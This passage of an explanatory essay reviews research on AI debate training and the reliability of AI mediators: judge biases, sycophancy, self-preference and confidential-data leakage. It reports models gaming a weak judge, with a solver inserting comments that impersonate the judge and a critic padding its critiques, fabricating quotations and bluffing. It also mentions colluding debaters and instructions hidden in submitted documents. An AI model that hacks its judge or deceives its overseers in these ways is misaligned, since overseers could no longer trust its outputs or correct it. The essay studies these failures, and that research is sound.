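3. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is r, the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.
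5. Training adjusts the model that plays Alice and Bob. The judge never changes.

They compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without Bob, and with training her on the true answers. On problems not used in training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with Bob and 77.3% with the true answers. Adding Bob therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is modest, and the figure for the true answers comes from a single training run.

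What happened after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. To see why this is valuable, suppose that Alice solves 70 problems out of 100 correctly throughout, but gets better at fooling the judge. (The figures are invented.)

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, out of 70 | 65 | 69 |
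| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 10 | 27 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Judge's correlation with the truth | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The last row is the measure Kenton and colleagues used, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TN is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

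A developer without an answer key sees only that reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, which looks like excellent progress. The developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't know when to stop training. A method that maintains its accuracy is therefore more useful than one whose accuracy peaks slightly higher but soon collapses.

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned crude tricks, inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Alice trained with Bob, she didn't learn to impersonate the judge or Bob, but she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

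Such tricks are dangerous partly because they work on almost any problem, so they carry over to new problems more easily than a piece of mathematics does. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. When Alice trained on true answers, she did much better on the problems she had practised than on new ones, but this gap grew much less when she trained on the judge's votes.

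### Why the critic needs a word limit

Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early trials his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. That ruins training for Alice, since a correct solution earns no more reward than a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues fixed the problem by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising Bob for going over. They think debaters trained this way will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

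The 150-word limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake, which is the kind a weak judge is most likely to miss without help.

Even with the limit, Bob wasn't honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and at first he often did. Late in training he rarely conceded anything, because he got no reward for it. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. He learned this only slowly, although he could be trained quite well to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

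Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider Bob's dishonesty acceptable in principle because developers would discard his part after training and keep only Alice's first answer. But the same model plays both Alice and Bob, and the experiment didn't test whether practising bluffing as Bob makes the model more willing to bluff elsewhere.

Rebuttals helped in one case, when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply kept the judge reliable for longer and brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply didn't help. This is compatible with what Elasky and colleagues found, because their critic had no reason to bluff and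 their more capable judges checked its claims.

To test robustness, the researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. The reward soon overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. This is a mild test, since a model that had acquired its own goal might not abandon it so easily. Debate also assumes that both debaters want to win. If they already shared a hidden aim, they could cooperate to fool the judge.

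### Two experiments with different results

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts got worse.

A solver can still learn from a judge whose accuracy is deteriorating. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject most correct answers, so that the judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A correct answer still earns three times as much reward on average, which is enough for the solver to learn from. But the difference shrinks as the critic improves, and if the judge comes to reject every answer, the solver can no longer learn from it.

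Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question in 2026 without training anything. For each of 28 questions, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 a question. They then imitated training by choosing the solutions that the judge liked best. If someone draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked k from the bottom is

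(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ

Ten draws from 50 solutions include the judge's favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. More draws therefore raise accuracy if the favourite is usually correct. On the programming questions, they lowered accuracy because the judge's favourites were often wrong, but when a critique was added, accuracy rose instead.

However, choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear difference compared with using an ordinary critic. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but the result challenges the idea that debaters need to train against each other. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on computer-checked proofs, where giving the solver more time to think helped more than debate did.

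| | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hard mathematics, with room to improve | Easier mathematics, nearly solved at the start | Programming, puzzles and proofs |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Constraint | Critiques of at most 50–150 words | Reasoning cut to 768 word fragments | No private reasoning |
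| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Choosing among samples |
| Effect of a stronger critic | Judge stayed reliable for longer | Judge became less reliable | No clear difference |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues largely to the task and the model. The Qwen model could solve most of the easier problems, so the researchers had to handicap it by shortening its reasoning. The word limit is at least as likely an explanation, because Bob also overwhelmed the judge when Kenton and colleagues ran their experiment without a limit. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time.

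The disagreement with Arcadia Alignment may come from a difference in method. In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, training Alice against a critic that never changed worked no better than training without a critic. Over a long training run, a solver has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks and exploit it on every problem. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions to a single question doesn't allow this, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges.

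### Group discussion followed by a vote

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a procedure in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. The procedure has no separate judge, and no model is rewarded for exposing another's mistake, so its results don't show whether judged debate works as a training method.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges, both alone and in groups. The models were given the correct answers and marked responses to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best jury of three, voting without discussion, was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points that took three times the work.

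When three judges discussed their verdicts, the group was less accurate than its best member alone in every arrangement. The judges criticised each other's verdicts for up to five rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy, and the best group of different models scored 84.5%, more than three points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that was right. They tested only small models and one discussion procedure.

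Juries add so little because models tend to make the same mistakes. If K judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about as much as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would be expected to do so less than once.

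A group of models can solve problems more accurately than one model, but mainly because it produces more answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models discussing a question for three rounds were 3 to 7 points more accurate than one model answering once on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. The advantage disappeared when one model answered nine times independently and its most common answer was used.

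### Disputes with no answer to check

Mathematics and programming problems let researchers check whether training has worked, but they also make the judge's job easier. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the competition problems by itself, and it could redo the calculation when Bob pointed to a faulty line. In the jersey dispute, a judge can't recover the missing record of the listing by calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no objective answer.

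Developers would also have trouble telling whether debate was working. To apply the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified, they would need cases with known answers to compare the critic with the judge. Past arbitration awards could supply those answers only where the arbitrators were right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a stronger AI judge that takes no part in training, which would expose tricks that work only on the weaker judge used in training. But if both judges reward the same empty phrases, their scores will rise together, and the high correlations among AI judges make this a real possibility.

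The training procedure would also be unfair if used as a hearing. Bob sees Alice's whole case before he speaks, and she cannot reply. When the judge wrongly rejects a correct solution in training, Alice loses some reward but gets thousands more attempts, whereas a buyer whose valid claim is rejected loses the money. An AI arbitrator hearing two AI advocates would have to give both a chance to answer, and should probably limit the length of their arguments and check their quotations.

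Debate looks most useful for the parts of a dispute that somebody can check. Suppose a mediator wins settlements by misstating the law to buyers. A critic could earn a reward by finding a statute or earlier case that contradicts the mediator, and the judge could read the passage. The mediator would lose reward for misstating the law, even if the buyer settled. None of the experiments above tried this, but it is similar to tasks where critics have helped.

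Whether $50 is a fair refund depends on values as well as facts. Two debaters could bring out what each side stands to lose and how similar disputes ended, and a good judge would want to know both. But two judges could agree on these facts and still choose different amounts, because one cares more about the buyer's need and the other about the seller's rights. Training on either judge's verdicts would teach an AI mediator that judge's idea of fairness.

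## What parties would need in order to rely on an AI mediator

Parties to a dispute would still need reasons to rely on an AI mediator trained by any of these methods. They would want it to be neutral, keep what they tell it confidential, and let them say no, and they would want someone to be accountable for its mistakes. Researchers have the most evidence about neutrality, because they can measure it without a real dispute.

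### Swapping what shouldn't matter

A neutral mediator reaches the same result when irrelevant details change. If a tester exchanges the names of the jersey buyer and seller, puts the seller's account first, or rewrites the buyer's angry messages calmly, the proposed refund should stay the same. Models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the tester has to subtract that noise. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, do this with

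E = (share of verdicts unchanged on a repeat) − (share unchanged after the swap)

If a mediator gives the same recommendation in 95 of 100 disputes when asked again, but in only 85 after the swap, E is the difference, 10 percentage points. The test detects favouritism but not bad judgement, since a mediator that always proposed a half refund would have an E of zero.

Lukassen and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers to a question, then swapped the order of the answers. The effect of order, E, was 37 and 21 points for two models from 2024, but no more than 6 points for any of five models from 2026. Order still affected all eight "typed decision models" in the study, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, and E reached 24 points for one of them. These models may well tempt a low-cost dispute service, because a typical 2026 language model costs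 37 times as much to run. The service could remove the effect of order by asking twice, with the parties' positions exchanged, and averaging the results.

Tone is a bigger worry in mediation, where people are often angry. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models were susceptible too. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a fair reason to score them lower. The debate experiments showed that human judges respond to style as well. A service could have another model restate both accounts in the same plain tone, but the mediator would then lose a useful sign of what each side cares about most.

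Adding a note that one answer came from a refugee or a woman, for example, changed no more verdicts than a note that it came from a software engineer. This is only partly reassuring, because in a real dispute identity shows in names, dialect and subject matter rather than in a label.

Findings on whether AI judges prefer longer answers seem to conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such preference in 21 judges on one standard test, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found it in most of its models, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred short answers. Lukassen and colleagues tested 2026 models that marked answers down for padding. The results may differ partly because some long answers contain more information and others only more words. A tester should therefore pad one side's account without adding facts.

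### Telling both sides they are right

A mediator can also favour whoever it is talking to. Klem and Peters (2026) tested this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each quarrel had two versions, one told by a person whom readers had judged not at fault and one told from the other side. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. The models had to say, without explaining, whether the teller was at fault.

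DeepSeek cleared both parties of blame in 82% of the quarrels when the researchers used its programming interface, but in only 43% when they used its consumer app. ChatGPT cleared both about 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the programming interface. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced this kind of test, found that models on average excused 42% of the conduct that the forum had condemned, and that some forms of this habit were hard to reduce with either better instructions or further training.

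A mediator that reads both accounts together has less opportunity to do this than one that meets each side alone. Tests on a consumer app reveal little about a mediator built on the programming interface, even if both use the same model, so the developer has to test the finished service and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. A disputant may hide instructions to the mediator inside a document, so the service should treat everything the parties submit as evidence, not as instructions.

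Kydd argued that a mediator can be useful without being neutral, because a side may believe only a mediator who favours it. But this works only if the parties know which side the mediator favours.

### When the mediator runs on one side's model

If the jersey seller's AI agent runs on the same model as the mediator, and the buyer's agent runs on a different one, the seller may gain an advantage that nobody intended.

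Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven gave the same answer:

D = (average rank from the other models) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

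D averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight. Ranks can be converted to head-to-head results, which are closer to a dispute between two sides. The table shows how often each model's answer beat a rival's. The middle column is calculated from the published ranks.

| Model | Other models judging | Judging its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62% | 94% |
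| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 14% | 19% |

Neutral judges would give these models an average of 50%, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. When the models judged themselves, they averaged 65%. If the same held in the jersey dispute, a seller with an even case would win about two-thirds of the time.

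Hiding the authors' names doesn't remove the bias, which appeared when the names were hidden and shrank slightly when they were revealed. The models presumably respond to familiar style or reasoning. In simulated consultations with patients, which are closer to mediation, D was about half as large. Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions.

Studies disagree about how common it is for AI judges to favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges did, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference among the three model families it checked. The parties would therefore need test results for the model they plan to use.

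A shared model also lets the seller test arguments on a private copy before submitting them. As an invented example, suppose the mediator's proposed refund averages $50 across different wordings of the same facts, with a standard deviation of $5. A seller who tries twenty wordings and submits the one that produces the lowest refund can expect a proposal of about $41. The buyer could do the same with access to that model, but may not know which model it is. A mediator that shares a model with the seller's agent might also overlook a mistake in the seller's argument for the same reason that the agent made it.

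The simplest remedy is a mediator from a developer whose models neither side uses. A panel of three mediators from different developers would also help. If one member favours the seller 65% of the time in evenly balanced cases, and the other two are neutral and decide independently, the majority favours the seller 57.5% of the time, which halves the bias. Either way, both sides should have to disclose their models. Human mediators are expected to disclose ties to a party, and a shared model seems similar enough to treat the same way.

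The risk that an AI mediator will prefer one side's prose is greatest when it assesses arguments or predicts a court's decision. It has less opportunity to do so if it only asks questions and passes on offers.

### Keeping two sets of secrets

A mediator has to use what each side says in private without revealing it to the other side, and a court should not be able to use it.

About a dozen US states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act of 2001, which generally lets parties keep what they said in mediation out of later proceedings. But the Act defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation", so someone who confides in software with no human mediator present can't be sure of the same protection. The parties can sign their own confidentiality agreement, although that may not stop an outsider from demanding the records in another case. They should also ask whether the model's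 developer stores the conversation, and for how long.

None of this stops the mediator from telling the other side a party's secrets. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested three small open models that had to answer questions about a document without revealing certain names and details in it. The models almost never leaked this information when asked ordinary questions, but when the questions were designed to extract it, two models leaked it every time and the third more than half the time.

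The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check each answer and a rewriting step to remove anything secret. Leaks fell to about 5% or less on all three tasks tested. The check takes about nine seconds and a rewrite another 29, which is acceptable in a written mediation but awkward in a live one. Semantic leaks, such as paraphrases, may be more common than measured, because the same kind of model filtered and scored the answers and could miss the same hints both times.

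A mediator can also reveal a secret without mentioning it. Suppose the mediator always proposes the midpoint between the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay. If the seller said $30 and the mediator proposes $55, the seller can work out that the buyer's limit is $80. A filter for forbidden words would not catch this. The mediator could blur its proposals, or test them on both sides without explaining where they came from, but a proposal that uses a secret will usually reveal something about it. Debate has a similar problem. Holland and colleagues showed that even an honest debate with a correct verdict can disclose information unnecessarily.

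### A model in a sealed environment

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a model act as a trusted third party in a sealed environment. In its simplest example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. The millionaires agree on a model, its instructions and what each may enter, and they limit its answers to "first" or "second". Cryptography can already solve this problem, but it becomes impractical when the question is whether two people's rambling accounts of a dispute leave room for a deal.

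The environment must have three properties:

- The model keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- Fixed rules control what goes in and comes out, and the parties can verify both the rules and the model.
- The model is good enough at the task, and behaves as the parties expect.

The proposal assumes that the seal holds, that the controls work, and that somebody has checked the model for hidden faults. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that current technology only partly achieves these properties and can't match the mathematical guarantees of cryptography. An attacker might learn something from how long the computer takes. Full verification normally requires making the model's internal numbers public, which also makes it easier for an attacker to practise on the model. Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether a 2024 model could tell if a map-colouring puzzle had a valid solution. It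 was right only 35% of the time, but did better when asked to write a program for the job.

Restricting the answers limits how much each use can reveal. With n possible answers, k uses reveal at most

k × log₂ n bits

In the jersey dispute, the buyer could enter the least he would accept and the seller the most she would pay, and the model would output only whether a deal was possible. A single answer reveals little, but if the seller's limit is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100, a buyer who can change his figure and ask again can find it in seven questions by halving the range each time. The model can't detect this because it retains nothing from previous questions, so the surrounding system has to limit the number of attempts.

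Duddu and He built a working version on sealed hardware. It signs a record of which model ran, with what instructions and inputs, and what it produced. The record doesn't expose the text itself because it contains hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the original. Signing added well under 1% to the running time.

With such a record, the parties could check whether a mediator follows its published rule. But the signature doesn't make the rule fair, and a disputant can still lie to a sealed mediator about what a settlement is worth.

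### Freedom to refuse

Hale and Gratch stress that an AI mediator must leave people free to decide for themselves, yet their own mediator proposed trades far more often than human volunteers did. These proposals can be very useful to people who are stuck, but someone without a lawyer may mistake a precise figure from a neutral-sounding machine for what the law requires.

A developer can test whether people are free to refuse a mediator's proposal. Simulated disputants could refuse politely, angrily or without a reason, while the developer records how often the mediator asks again and whether it exaggerates the risks of going to court. With real people, the developer could choose at random whether the mediator proposes terms or only asks questions, then ask those who settled a week later whether they would sign the same settlement again. If proposals raised the settlement rate but also the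 share of people who regretted settling, the mediator would be pushing too hard.

The remedies are mostly easy to implement. The mediator can ask before proposing anything, offer more than one package, and say plainly that there is no penalty for refusing. It should also not tell a later judge which side refused. Letting either side withdraw within a few days would protect people who agreed late at night to end the argument, though it would leave the other side uncertain for a little longer.

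To refuse a settlement sensibly, people also need some idea of the alternative, and they increasingly get it from AI. Klem and Peters worry about a two-tier system in which people with technical skills get franker advice than everyone else. Across all their measures, ChatGPT's answers were sycophantic 82% of the time in the app and 64% through the programming interface. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, so an app isn't always the worse adviser. But a seller with a custom-built adviser might learn that her case is weak and settle early, while a buyer with a free app hears that he is right and turns down a good offer. The dispute service could give both sides the same adviser and keep its conversations from the mediator.

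### Whether people accept AI in this role

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025. Participants read a story about a dispute between a landlord and a tenant that an AI system settles in court without a human judge. Asked whether the benefits of such a system outweigh the risks, they gave an average of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly in favour. Their most common worry was that the AI would make mistakes, followed by the lack of a human element. The most common benefits they saw were saving time and money.

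People who thought AI recommendations were generally fair were more accepting of AI mediation. Their opinion of the German legal system made no detectable difference, so the study offers little evidence that people want AI because they distrust judges. The study called this use mediation but did not specify whether the AI's solution would bind the parties, so respondents may have been rating something closer to an AI judge.

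The studies reviewed by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy generally find that people prefer a human decision-maker, though the preference depends on the task and on how much control they keep over the outcome. In an experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, people thought a hearing was less fair when an algorithm decided it. Doubts about accuracy explained 29% of the difference, and losing the chance to be heard explained only 2%. If that holds for mediation, better performance might lead people to accept an AI mediator sooner than a warmer manner would. In another study, people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer when they didn't know who had written it, but relied more on the lawyer when they did know.

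Much of this research is older than today's models, and most of it relies on questions about imaginary cases. People who have used AI mediators are fairly positive about them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they were discussing public policy, not settling a dispute of their own.

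### Who answers for a bad settlement

A buyer who settles for $10 because an AI mediator misstated the law will want someone to put it right, most obviously the company that offered the service. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A mediation company would probably also have to compensate a party whom its system misinformed about the law, unless its contract validly excluded liability. It is much less clear that anyone would have to pay for an honest but poor proposal.

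Human mediators don't set a high standard for accountability. In *Wagshal v. Foster* (1994), a US appeals court gave a lawyer appointed by a court to help settle a case the same immunity from lawsuits as a judge.

Confidentiality makes mistakes in mediation harder to prove. In *Cassel v. Superior Court* (2011), a client said his own lawyers had pressed him during a mediation to accept $1.25 million, less than he had told them he would take. The California Supreme Court held that he couldn't use their private conversations about the mediation as evidence against them. A party misled by an AI mediator could have the same difficulty proving it.

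The parties could keep the mediation confidential and still allow complaints about the mediator to be investigated by agreeing at the start to a signed and sealed record. An independent body could open it if one of them complained about the mediator, but neither could use it in the original dispute. The Uniform Mediation Act already makes an exception to its mediation privilege for misconduct claims against mediators. The record should include the exact version of the model, because the developer may have replaced it by the time anyone complains.

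Running the case again is a poor substitute for an appeal. Lukassen and colleagues found that language models from 2026 repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on the harder of two sets of questions. If each rerun has a 9% chance of changing the verdict, a party allowed five reruns has a 38% chance of getting at least one different verdict. An appeal should therefore go to a person, or at least to a different model that looks for a specific error. In mediation, parties are best protected before signing, when they can still refuse. In binding decisions, somebody has to take responsibility for the reasoning, which the Quebec court found missing when it annulled an arbitrator's award.

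### When an AI agent can bind its owner

If the buyer sends an AI agent to the mediation, the seller needs to know that the agent's acceptance will bind the buyer. American law generally treats a program as a tool of the person using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So if the buyer tells his agent to accept no less than $40 and it accepts $10, he may well be bound, particularly if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

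A written mandate that sets out what the agent may agree to would make this safer for both sides. But showing it to the seller would reveal the buyer's limit. A sealed mediator could read the mandate and confirm only that a proposed settlement falls within it. The mandate should require the owner to confirm anything they would find hard to undo, such as giving up a home or a job.

The mandate also has to cover more than price. An agent with permission to accept $40 might promise to delete the buyer's review, or to drop a second complaint, because nobody told it not to. The safe default is to bar the agent from giving up anything the mandate doesn't cover.

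### Disputes that need a human listener

Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy ask what it would mean for people to go through a dispute without meeting a human third party, even if AI performs as well as one. Some of the Germans surveyed by Kieslich and colleagues had a similar concern, and one objected that AI can't grasp "the individual, emotional, and social aspects of a conflict". Two siblings fighting over their mother's house may care less about the price than about who looked after her. An AI mediator can reply sympathetically, but it hasn't lost a parent, and the siblings may have come partly to be understood by someone who has.

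Human mediators cost money and take time to find, so many people would have no mediator without an AI one. A tenant arguing over a $300 deposit can't sensibly pay a professional $200 an hour, so the alternative to an AI mediator is giving up.

This is a strong argument for offering AI mediation, but not for withdrawing human mediation. Once a court or company has a cheap automated service, it will be tempted to cut the expensive human one, and people who wanted a human mediator will end up with an AI. For consent to be meaningful, the service would need to ask both sides at the start whether they want a human mediator, and publish the wait for one. A tenant who needs the deposit back for the next flat doesn't have much of a choice if the wait is six months.
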